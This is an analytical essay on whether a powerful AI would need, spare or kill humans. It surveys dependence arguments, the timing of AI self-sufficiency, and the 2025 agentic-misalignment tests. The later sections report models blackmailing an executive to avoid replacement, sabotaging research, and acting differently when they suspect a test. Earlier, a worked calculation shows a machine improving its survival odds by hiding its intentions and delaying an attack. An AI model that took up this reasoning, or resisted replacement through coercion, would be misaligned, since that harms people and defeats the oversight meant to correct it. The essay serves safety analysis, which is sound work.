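This is a good answer to anyone who finds the weakness of the theorems reassuring, because a flaw in a proof of danger doesn't prove safety. But it gives the defenders no estimate of how likely power-seeking is. Tarsney offers 50/50 as an illustration and says that he has given no reason to think the goals of real systems are anything like random. "Power-seeking tendencies" could also mean anything from avoiding an interruption to taking over the world, and only behavior close to a takeover would be a catastrophe.

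The mathematics can also imply that a machine has a reason not to harm people. Thorstad reports Gallow's suggestion that disempowering humans might reduce a machine's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The effect would be much stronger for a machine that needed people to run its power stations, because killing them would soon shut it down and remove its other options. For as long as it needed those people, it would have the same reason to keep them alive as to avoid being switched off.

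## 2012 to 2023: The argument that killing all humans would end the machine

In 2012 Kaj Sotala was preparing a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI. One category, "They Will Need Us", covered claims that AI will always need something humans have and will therefore preserve them. He was sure he had often heard this argument but had only two sources for it, so he asked the readers of an online forum for more.

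His two sources were Butler's letter of 1863 and the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who had used a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that no machine can be equivalent to a human mind. A reader replied that even if Lucas was right, this would be an odd reason for a machine to spare anyone, because the machine would have to regret killing humanity on the grounds that nobody was left to prove a certain kind of mathematical statement.

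### Needing people and trading with them

Sotala wanted arguments that a machine would lose something irreplaceable if it destroyed humanity. He already had enough sources for the different claim that machines would gain more by trading with people than by killing them.

That claim relies on the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write ten programs or repair ten pumps in an hour, while a man can repair two pumps and can't program at all. The machine is better at both jobs, but every pump he repairs gives it time to write another program. It therefore gains by hiring him, as long as it pays him less per pump than a program is worth.

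The journal version of *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey first published as a technical report in 2013, explains why trade might not protect people. The most a machine would pay a person could be less than that person needs to live on. The survey cites the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses, which peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell to fewer than two million by 1924 as the internal combustion engine replaced them. There was always some wage at which a horse could have kept its job, but that wage didn't cover its feed. A machine could also eliminate the person and replace them with a better trading partner, such as a second machine.

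If a machine can't replace people, it has a stronger reason to keep them, because it would have to feed them even at a loss. But this protection lasts only until the machine finds a replacement, and horses were also indispensable until people replaced them.

The journal version discusses several reasons for doing nothing, including that AI is too distant to worry about, that it poses little risk, and that it wouldn't matter if machines replaced us. "They Will Need Us" is not among them. Sotala and Yampolskiy do mention dependence on people when they discuss how fast machines could become powerful. An AI might design faster computers, run on them and then design even faster ones, but only as fast as people could build the hardware. They add that factories may be largely automated by the time such an AI exists.

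### Vinge's two reasons

One person who answered Sotala had interviewed Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", and still had the notes. Vinge had given two reasons why machines might keep people.

He compared life to threaded code, a style of programming in which a program consists mostly of calls to small routines, which may call others in turn. Deleting a routine that looks useless may break a distant part of the program. A machine would find it similarly hard to remove every dependency on people. It might work out that it needed the engineers in a chip factory but overlook the people who supply their food, treat their illnesses and teach their replacements.

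Vinge also thought of humanity as a backup system. If some disaster destroyed all the machines, people would build their way up to a singularity again, because doing so is in our nature.

The point about dependencies is the better of the two. A cautious machine may not know which people it could do without, so it has a reason to spare far more of them than it can see a use for. Keeping people as a backup is useful only to a machine that cares whether machines exist at all. A chess robot, for example, would gain nothing if people rebuilt civilisation and produced a robot that preferred draughts. *But why would the AI kill us?* draws the opposite conclusion from people's ability to build machines. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival, so the first has a reason to stop them.

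Other readers suggested that a machine would keep humans for study. It might one day meet aliens, and the history of the only intelligent species it knew could help it predict what the aliens would be like. But this would save people only if the machine could think of no better use for the resources needed to keep them, and detailed records might do just as well.

None of these reasons can restrain a machine that hasn't thought of them, so some writers have addressed the machines directly. Turchin (2017), in *Message to Any Future AI*, gives several instrumental reasons for an AI not to exterminate humanity, and says the text needs no implementation beyond an AI reading it early on. Miller (2023) makes a similar attempt in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*. Chakrabarti (2025), in *Epistle to the Successor*, names Yampolskiy as one of Miller's co-authors. In another paper, *Will Artificial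 Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller writes that our best chance may be that even an AI with the wrong goals sees some practical benefit in preserving us. He cautiously puts humanity's chance of survival between 10 and 40 per cent.

One of the appeal's reasons for sparing humanity is option value, meaning that the machine could change its mind later, which it couldn't do after killing everyone. This resembles Turner's result that most randomly rewarded agents keep their options open, and it has the same limits, because sparing people may close off other options. One reader, replying as an indifferent machine, granted that humans might be useful in the long run. The same reader worried that such arguments might persuade a machine to keep people alive without giving it any reason to make their lives worth living.

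### Heninger's case

Jeffrey Heninger set out the practical side of the argument in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post for AI Impacts, which researches the likely effects of AI. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, or AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. An AI Impacts newsletter (2023) lists the post among the group's work for April to June of that year.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead at once. Heninger replied that humanity could lose such a conflict without the AI winning it, because if everyone died tomorrow, the AI probably wouldn't survive either.

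AI systems run on electricity from a grid whose power plants people operate. The grid has many parts that can break, and someone has to make and install the replacements. People are still essential at many stages of this work.

The chips also wear out. Heninger estimates that a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most large AI systems, lasts about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step depends on only a few important companies, and the steps are spread across the world, so an AI that took over one factory would still need what all the others produce.

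It also could not simply look up how to run them, because much of the knowledge is local and unwritten, and engineers pass it on through apprenticeship and experience. Other organisations have found this knowledge hard to copy, even though they could hire people and buy equipment.

Heninger accepts that an extremely intelligent AI might work all this out for itself, but says it couldn't be confident of success without trying. If it killed everyone first, its survival would depend on skills it had never tested.

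Killing all humans would be a gamble even for a very capable machine. Suppose it needs twenty skills to keep itself running, from purifying silicon to repairing transformers, and has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right without practice. If the chances are independent, it will get all twenty right only about 36 per cent of the time. In practice they wouldn't be fully independent, since a machine that could make chips could probably mend a water pump, but a single missing skill could still be fatal.

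The result changes a great deal if the machine can try again after failing. With a second attempt at each skill, and the same chance of success each time, it would master all twenty about 95 per cent of the time. The strength of Heninger's case therefore depends on how long the machine could keep running while it learned.

### What a machine could do about it

Better robots would reduce the risk, but Heninger doesn't think they would remove it. Most people have hands as capable as a chip engineer's, but they still can't make chips.

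A patient machine could practise supporting itself before it attacked. Heninger replies that people could tell fairly easily if a superintelligent AI were manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid, even though it may be very hard to tell whether it is deceiving its makers about its goals. People might even ask it to demonstrate that it could reproduce itself, for example by designing a self-copying space probe, but he thinks the danger of such a request would be obvious to them.

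The machine might instead persuade or enslave the people who already have the skills, and rely on them until it learned to do without them. Heninger concedes that this could work if all the relevant people cooperated, but he thinks it would be much harder than winning over a small, carefully chosen group, because the people who keep the supply chain going live all over the world.

Finally, a machine might not care that it was dooming itself. Heninger says the scenario he is criticising already assumes a machine with long-term goals, which it can't pursue once it has broken down. His argument wouldn't apply to a machine without such goals, but that machine would also have less reason to seize resources and kill people. He adds that some humans kill others and then themselves, so the possibility deserves attention, though it worries him less than killing for power.

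The main criticism in the comments on the AI Impacts blog post is that Heninger didn't try to solve the problem from the AI's side. The commenter agrees that a power-seeking AI would need a world fit for humans for some time, and thinks the interesting question is how long. The commenter accuses Heninger of exaggerating the difficulties by overlooking obvious partial solutions. The comment suggests imagining a human with as much influence as people might soon give to AIs, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking whether that person could do anything to make it easier for an AI to keep running without people.

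A machine might partly solve this problem by rationing its chips. If it ran a tenth of them and stored the rest as spares, and the spares didn't age in storage, its supply would last fifty to seventy years instead of five to seven. It would have only a tenth of the computing power and would still have to maintain the power plants, but it could manage with much less of the grid because homes and factories would no longer use electricity. It could learn to make chips after people disappeared, as long as it did so before the spares ran out.

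The chief financial officer could help the machine without doing anything suspicious. Automating a data centre's maintenance might save her company money, and she would probably announce it to the shareholders. Heninger's point about detection is strongest against a machine that has to build its independence in secret. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already described a strong economic incentive to replace workers wherever machines can do the job affordably, so people might build most of that independence for the machine.

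Replies to a copy of Heninger's post on another site, also titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, include a different objection, that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would presumably be capable enough to have secured its independence already, or at least to notice that it hadn't. This is a fair reply to Heninger's use of Yudkowsky's scenario, though the ability to destroy something doesn't imply the ability to run it. Another commenter expected that keeping some humans around, possibly for several generations, would take an expansionist AI the least time and the fewest resources.

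### Comparing the machine's chances

Suppose a machine cares only about its own survival. If it leaves people in control, there is a 0.3 chance that they will eventually switch it off, so it has a 0.7 chance of surviving. If it destroys humanity, nobody can switch it off, but it survives only if its infrastructure outlasts the people who maintained it. It could also try to take control and keep people working. This has a 0.75 chance of succeeding, which would make the machine safe. If it fails, people shut the machine down.

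| What the machine does | Chance of survival if its infrastructure would probably fail without people | Chance of survival if its infrastructure would probably last |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves people in control | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Destroys humanity | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Takes control and keeps human workers | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Heninger argues that destroying people is by far the machine's worst choice while it depends heavily on them. Once its infrastructure can run without people, destroying them becomes its best choice, even though the machine is no more hostile than before. Taking control is better for the machine than coexistence in both cases, because the workers would keep the power on either way.

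The numbers are invented, and the advantage of taking control is small. If the attempt had only a 0.65 chance of success, the machine would do better to leave people in charge. The real chance might be even lower because, as Heninger points out, the necessary workers are widely scattered. The machine would also do better to coexist with people if they had only a 0.2 chance of switching it off.

A machine that people were very unlikely to switch off would have even less reason to attack. Some people have suggested that a self-interested AI would earn money online, pay its own server bills and run quietly on many computers. If that gave it a 0.95 chance of survival, coexisting with people would be a better choice than destroying them, even when its infrastructure was reliable. People would then be safe from attack but unable to correct the machine, which was Russell's objection to Zador's robot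 with a force field around its off switch. The machine might still worry that people would build a rival.

The table leaves out the option of waiting before taking control. Suppose the 0.3 risk of shutdown is spread evenly over ten years, and the machine needs three years to make its infrastructure reliable. It has about a 0.9 chance of getting through those three years, and then a 0.9 chance of surviving without people. Its overall chance of survival is about 0.81, which is better than it would get from permanent coexistence or from taking control at once. This machine would postpone its attack because it still depends on people, and for those three years it would look the same as a machine that never planned to attack.

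If the preparations carried a further 0.2 risk that people would notice and shut the machine down, its chance of success would fall to about 0.65, and coexistence would be better than waiting. But that risk would mostly disappear if people were automating the power plants and factories for their own reasons.

The comparison is also based only on the machine's survival. A machine that could survive almost equally well with or without people might base its decision on other things, such as whether it had a use for their land or placed some value on their lives.

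### Whom dependence would protect

The dependence argument assumes that the machine is instrumentally rational. It spares people because it needs them to keep it running, and it wants to keep running so that it can pursue its other goals. *The AI apocalypse myth*, a popular version of the argument, explicitly uses instrumental convergence to explain why AIs would want to exist, and then says that people who predict disaster have forgotten that an AI can't exist without humans.

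The argument assumes that the machine wants to survive, so anyone who thinks, as Suleyman does, that language models have no such drive can't also expect them to spare us in order to survive. The two positions could still work as alternatives, since a machine that doesn't care about survival may have no reason to attack, while one that does may have a reason not to. But a machine might care about finishing some task and very little about what happened to it afterwards.

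Even when the argument succeeds, it gives the machine a reason to protect only the people and services it needs. That group could be large, given the hidden dependencies Vinge described. Power-plant workers need food, housing and medical care, and if the machine expected to need workers in forty years, it would also need children and schools. It wouldn't need elections or a free press, and it would have a reason to prevent strikes. When Sotala asked for arguments, one reader remarked that needing humans is not the same as a good outcome. The reader mentioned the Blight, a malevolent superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels, which also needs intelligent beings.

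*The AI apocalypse myth* compares AI's dependence on people to people's dependence on plants and animals, which we grow in abundance. A commenter replied that most of the animals on Earth are now livestock, and that this has not turned out well for them. Another pointed out that Uber needed human drivers to make money but still tried to develop driverless cars, and that the drivers kept working for Uber anyway.

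The author eventually agreed that AIs would stop needing humans, as a child grows independent of its parents. But the author said a highly intelligent child would have no reason to murder them, and hoped that empathy would increase with intelligence. By then the discussion was about what the machine would value, which can't be inferred from whether it needs humans. A child usually spares its parents because it loves them, or at least because it was brought up not to kill people. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a machine could be highly intelligent without feeling the same way.

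A machine's dependence on people is also weaker protection if the machine plans only a short way ahead. If its goal is to finish a task by Friday, it does not need chips that will still work in six years. Heninger is right that such a machine has less reason to gather power, and killing everyone would rarely help it meet a deadline. But it could seriously damage something people depend on, because later losing the people who maintain it would not count against the plan.

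A mistaken belief can keep an AI from killing people or lead it to kill them. One of Sotala's readers wondered whether it would be enough to convince an AI that it was in a simulation and that a cleverer overseer would punish it for killing humanity. That might restrain the AI for as long as it believed the story. The robots in *R.U.R.* killed the people they needed because nobody had told them about the formula.

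A machine could make that mistake without being very intelligent. One commenter on Heninger's post compared the danger to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war, and imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity. The successor would play the part of an evil AI, and would be capable enough to cause a catastrophe but not to see that the catastrophe would harm it too. When it later needed a repair, it would try to phone the people who could help, but none would be left.

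## 2025 and 2026: How long machines will depend on people

The dependence argument holds only as long as machines need people. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a test for when that need would end. AI systems would be self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, they could go on copying themselves indefinitely using the robots, factories and power stations under their control.

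Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. She wanted a milestone whose meaning people couldn't weaken, as she thinks they have done with "artificial general intelligence". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, she describes a panel at which about seven of the ten speakers expected AI by 2030 that could do everything humans can do. Eight of the ten then said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed a few of them, they said we more or less had such AI already. It would be harder to claim that AI had already reached a milestone that required machines to mine their own quartz.

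### What self-sufficiency requires

Just to stay switched on, the machines would need robots to repair the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. They could multiply at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. They would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new buildings and power plants. If they kept growing, they would use up their usual materials and pollute their surroundings, and a geomagnetic storm might destroy them if they hadn't prepared for it. Cotra thinks they would eventually need science well beyond anything humans have discovered.

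Cotra's test depends on what people have handed over to AI as well as on what AI can do. A system might know how to run every power station in Europe, but if people still ran them, it might not be able to build the robots it needed quickly enough after the people died. Cotra accepts this because she expects companies to automate chip and power production soon after AI becomes good enough. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

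If AI systems killed everyone before reaching this point, Cotra writes, "they would be taking themselves down with us". That is true of a machine that aims to last indefinitely. A machine relying on a stockpile of spare chips would fail her test, but if its plans needed only thirty years, losing people might not spoil them. She also thinks AI systems could take control of the world while people still did some of the physical work, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

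### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Machines' dependence on people would probably fade gradually. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra marks three points in that decline by asking what would happen to an industry's output if all the people were removed from it. Farm output would fall to zero, because a combine harvester can't bring in a crop on its own. She says the same has always been true of every major industry.

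Suppose that a chip factory makes 100 chips a day with people and AI working together, and would make 30 with people alone. It reaches what Cotra calls adequacy when AI alone could make even one chip a day. It reaches parity when AI alone could make more than 30, since losing the AI would then reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when AI alone could make more than 100, because the people would then be lowering output. Chess has already reached supremacy. A person teamed with a chess program can still draw against another program, but only by letting their own program choose every move.

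Cotra applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, the machines inside them and the power plants. She thinks AI is very close to research adequacy and wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it had already reached it. It would be hard to tell, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could only just do it. She expects research parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year, because AI companies would by then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. The resulting systems could probably learn to mine or operate robots from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

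Production matters more than research to the dependence argument, because a machine that can do its own research still needs electricity. Even machines that could keep production going without people would still depend on them if chips wore out faster than the machines could replace them. With six million chips that each lasted six years, they would have to make a million a year to keep the same number.

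An AI that could survive without people would still, for some time, produce less if it killed them. If the AI in the example could make 40 chips a day alone, and 40 were enough to keep it running, killing its human workers would lose it 60 chips a day. At supremacy, it would lose no output without them. Cotra says that by the time AI reached supremacy in production, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

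### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and could well come sooner. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

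Cotra told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that she thought AI would probably surpass the best human experts at any work they could do remotely from a computer in the early 2030s. Perhaps a year or two after that, she thought, such systems might control enough machinery to run the chip factories, do the repairs and gather the raw materials.

Lee is cautious because he has watched robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots carrying lunches around George Mason University. They worked so well that he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. He also mentions Waymo, whose self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, when nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

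Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because their software isn't good enough. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have sensors that could record what a hand feels, so they lack the data to train a robot. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, just as self-driving cars use radar and lasers as well as cameras. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs, though people might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

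He is also worried about repairs. A human body can work for decades and heal from small cuts, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and need mending after a few days. A workforce of robots could still function with weekly breakdowns if repairs were quick. If each robot works 100 hours a week and another robot can fix it in four, repairs take up 4 per cent of the workforce's time. But if each repair takes 100 hours, the robots spend all their time repairing each other.

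Machines would need practical knowledge as well as good hands to run a chip factory. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but their equipment and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this kind of knowledge because doing so will be profitable. She also expects AI to get much better at unfamiliar jobs, so that it could start a new task badly and improve by trial and error.

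Lee doubts that the profits would be so large. If machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories, as he supposes, replacing the remaining people would save their salaries without producing many more chips. Collier replies that the United States has struggled to build up its own chip industry partly because it lacks trained workers. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to exceed what TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, is preparing to supply. She would like someone to find out how much of TSMC's physical work machines already do, then do the same for the rest of the supply chain and track the changes each year.

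Cotra and Lee also consider whether very capable AI might do without humanoid robots by developing tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Cotra doesn't think anyone can be confident that this is very unlikely. Lee thinks it could take decades. He points out that people build aircraft that outperform birds in some respects, yet have no idea how to build a bird that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a real one.

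### How many people machines would need

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She asked him about a future in which AI had all the expertise and needed people only for unskilled physical work, with workers wearing head cameras and hearing instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this might be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people altogether, though he hopes the workers would refuse.

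Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks this is far too low, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world. If a vital material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Others have to climb telephone poles or lay cables in crawl spaces. He first guessed that tens of millions of people would be needed, then said he didn't know whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

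The number of workers a machine needed would affect people's bargaining power. If it needed tens of millions in many countries, they could stop it by refusing to work. Cotra warns that if it needed only a thousand, coerced or willing people might be enough. Almost everyone else would then lose the protection of being needed, even though the machine was still not self-sufficient.

### How many robots there are

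*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the world produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière warn that this pace may not last. Most of these robots can't do much useful work, and people buy them mainly for research or marketing. Manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, but production in that more established market doubles only about every eight years.

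Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots became so useful that demand soared at the end of 2027. New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into a joint's slower, stronger movement. If all of today's suitable reducers went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 a year. Robots with very dexterous hands might need at least three times as many reducers, so solving Lee's problem with hands could make the shortage worse. Allowing for expansion, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

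These figures assume the breakthrough that Lee doubts, but they suggest that the time needed to build factories doesn't alone rule out Cotra's forecast. The size of the robot workforce would also depend heavily on durability, since ten million new robots a year could sustain 100 million if each lasted ten years, but only 10 million if each lasted one. The estimates also assume that human engineers and workers do the building. Denain and Rivière expect that robots could speed up production by helping to build more robots, but only once the first few waves are in use.

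### How small a base could survive

Most of that debate is about replacing workers in something like today's economy. A machine that didn't have to compete on price or supply billions of customers might manage with far less. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued this in 2025 in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, his post about the possibility of superintelligence that needs very little computing power.

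Another commenter had claimed that robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months if modern civilisation disappeared. Byrnes asked what exactly would break. He imagined that all humans had died and left behind one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It ran on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controlled two robots. Every time the robots salvaged another chip and panel, they could start another copy. Solar cells can last for thirty years, and if one robot broke, the other could repair it. Byrnes granted that it would be a long time before the AI could run a chip industry, but he thought it could live on the chips people had left in their homes and data centres while it learned.

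The commenter answered that the power stations would fail within weeks and the grid would collapse within days. Byrnes replied that he had given the AI a solar panel so it wouldn't need a grid. He admitted that home solar panels often shut down when the grid does, but thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries and wire. The commenter, who had not noticed that the AI was off the grid, now agreed that it could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

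Byrnes's AI is unusually small, and the commenter expected the first dangerous systems to need much more computing power. A leading data-centre chip draws roughly 700 watts at full load, while a 400-watt solar panel might average 70 watts over day and night. Running one chip continuously would take about ten panels and some batteries, which two robots could perhaps manage. An AI running on ten thousand chips would need about 100,000 panels, and if it relied on the grid, it would have only a few days to connect them.

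The AI would also have to make its chips last. Heninger estimated that they would last five to seven years, while Byrnes cites reports that they can work for decades. Both could be right, because an AI that couldn't replace its chips would have good reason to keep them cooler and cleaner than a company does.

Byrnes thinks the AI could eventually make chips with a much simpler industry than ours. Chip companies have to keep costs down, so they use enormously complicated machines that print chips quickly. An alternative is to draw the patterns with an electron beam. This is very slow, but Byrnes says the equipment is far easier to build, and an AI with no competitors could fill huge warehouses with it.

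It is hard to know how much of this to believe. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have seldom worked out how difficult particular technologies would be for it. It cites one public exception, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which he finds could double in size in weeks. But Binder assumes an economy with abundant robot labour, whereas Byrnes's AI has only two robots.

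Byrnes gives a good reason to doubt that a machine would certainly destroy itself by killing everyone. But a machine would be foolish to start with two robots if it could wait for people to build millions.

### When machines no longer need people

Nate Soares, who worked with Benson-Tilsen on the theorem about regions, argues that a machine that neither loved nor hated people would still be a danger to them once it could manage without them. He reasons that, as in their model, a machine that could use more energy would take the Earth's too, even if there was plenty elsewhere, as long as it gained more energy than it used to get it.

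The machine might kill people without using what they have. Soares points out that the Earth would freeze if the machine surrounded the sun with solar collectors. As with the machine that drained a town's reservoir, the deaths would be a side effect and would not help the machine. The coffee robot would have no use for the sun, so the argument applies only to machines with much larger goals and the power to pursue them.

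Comparative advantage makes people worth hiring only if their work is worth at least what it costs to deal with them. Having something to offer, as defenders of trade reply that people still would, is therefore not enough. Suppose a man's repairs are worth 10 to the machine, but it has to spend 12 on instructing him, checking his work and feeding him. It would do better without him even if he worked for free. Cotra's definition of supremacy describes this situation across a whole industry, so anyone who relies on trade to protect people has to explain why machines would never reach supremacy.

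Unlike engines, horses could find their own food, heal and breed, but engines still replaced most of them. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable machine could take people apart and use the material to make a better trading partner. He thinks people keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the same material into anything more useful, and that the number of cows might fall sharply if people learned to grow meat in laboratories.

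A more promising reply is that a powerful machine would give up very little by sparing people. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so a machine could leave us our share and keep almost everything else. Burning every living thing on Earth wouldn't gain it much either. Soares recalls, from an old calculation that he hasn't checked recently, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area.

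A machine that could spare people by giving up very little would still have to care about them at least slightly to do it. A builder who cares nothing for ants won't move a wall by an inch to save their nest, though he might if he cared slightly. If a machine valued our survival at a millionth of what it could achieve with all the sun's energy, it would have ample reason to leave us our sunlight. The agent described earlier also cared a little about people, but it took their resources because it valued those more. Here the sunlight is worth so little to the machine that even slight concern for people would outweigh it.

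But besides giving up some sunlight, the machine would have to guard against people building a rival, which could be a greater burden. A machine that cared slightly about people might keep them alive but stop them from building anything dangerous, much as people who like horses keep them around but decide how many there will be.

Soares also thinks that making a machine care even this much about people, in a way that lasted as it grew more capable, would be almost as hard as making it share human values in general. The machine might care about something that only resembles people, and prefer puppets made from their atoms. He would almost certainly be right if developers drew its goals at random, because hardly any random goals involve people. His claim is less certain for a system trained on human writing, where concern for other people appears on almost every page, but so do many grudges.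 If people were no longer useful to a machine and keeping them took almost none of its resources, a slight dislike of them could matter as much as a slight fondness.

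## 2025 and 2026: Blackmail tests and learned characters

Pinker, Zador and LeCun expected machines to lack human aggression because machines had not evolved. Language models have not evolved either, but they learned to write from people who had, and they might use what they learned about jealousy or fear for more than writing stories. In 2025 tests, language models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a man to prevent their own replacement. A frightened person might do the same, but so might a machine without fear, such as Russell's coffee robot.

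### The blackmail test

The AI company Anthropic first described the blackmail in a document it published with its model Claude Opus 4. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, calls it one of the document's most entertaining details and notes that it attracted a lot of media attention. In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models and used the term "agentic misalignment", which TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes as choosing harmful actions to achieve a goal or stay in operation.

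In the best-known scenario, the model works as an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It reads company emails showing that another AI system is about to replace it and that the chief technology officer in charge of the change is having an affair. Because the model can send emails, it can threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancels the replacement.

*Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, says the researchers gave the models harmless goals, such as a vague instruction to serve American interests, then tested what happened when the company changed direction and the goal no longer fitted. Every model misbehaved in some way. Besides blackmail, *Literature Review*, one reader's account of the study, lists corporate espionage and "lethal inaction", in which a model lets somebody die.

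Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time, but DLA Piper says the models had no ethical options available. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary company's email assistant would blackmail anyone.

### Survival, loyalty or a good story

A model in this position might want to survive for its own sake, or it might want to serve American interests and need to survive to do that. Researchers can separate the two motives by changing the emails. If the new system would pursue the same goal just as well, the model lacks the coffee robot's reason to survive, and blackmail would suggest that it valued its own continuation. If the company dropped the goal but kept the model, blackmail would suggest loyalty to the goal. *Literature Review* names threats of replacement and conflicting objectives as triggers,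 and says that the models needed no adversarial prompting. A survival instinct can't easily explain everything the models did, because a conflict over objectives doesn't in itself threaten the model.

The reasoning models write before acting also sounds more like the coffee robot's than a frightened person's. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example from a model with the goal of serving American interests. The model writes that decommissioning "would end my ability to do so", acknowledges that blackmail is ethically grey, and decides to use the affair because the stakes are high. It expresses no anger at the man it is about to threaten. This appears to be instrumental aggression, like that of the robber who wants the money in the till.

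But a novelist could write the same passage for a villain. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the emails as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. The emails include a secret affair, a victim whose job suits the plot and, in one run, a deadline seven minutes away, so a model good at predicting stories would predict blackmail.

In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Calculation alone doesn't easily explain this difference, because the coffee robot would reach the same conclusion under any name.

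Even so, a character in a story can calculate, so a model that plays a scheming AI well will scheme well, and the victim will receive the same email either way. A better way to find out what drives the behaviour would be to vary the blackmail's chance of success. A model that was calculating should stop when the threat was unlikely to work, while one that was following the plot should respond more to how dramatic the emails were.

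Results may also depend on whether the model believes the emails are real. A model that suspects a test might behave well to pass it, or badly because it thinks it is only playing a part. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such an effect in a later scenario, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could secretly sabotage an experiment it objected to. In 12 of 20 runs, the model remarked that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those runs and in 4 of the other 8. These are too few runs to show whether suspicion affects behavior, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

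### The Assistant as a character

In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah published a general theory of such behaviour, the persona selection model. They claim that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, including AI systems, and that post-training refines one of these, the Assistant. In their view, the Assistant's traits largely explain how the finished system behaves. They say that the idea is not new and that they wanted to name it and gather the evidence.

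Some of the best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. In the original experiment, researchers trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The model then began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, although the code mentioned neither.

Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code. Someone who slips a security hole into a program without warning the user may be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more likely. The same reasoning explains why a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

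The theory also explains why a model can learn to write the same insecure code without becoming hostile in general if users in the training examples explicitly ask for it, because writing the code is then a sign of obedience. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

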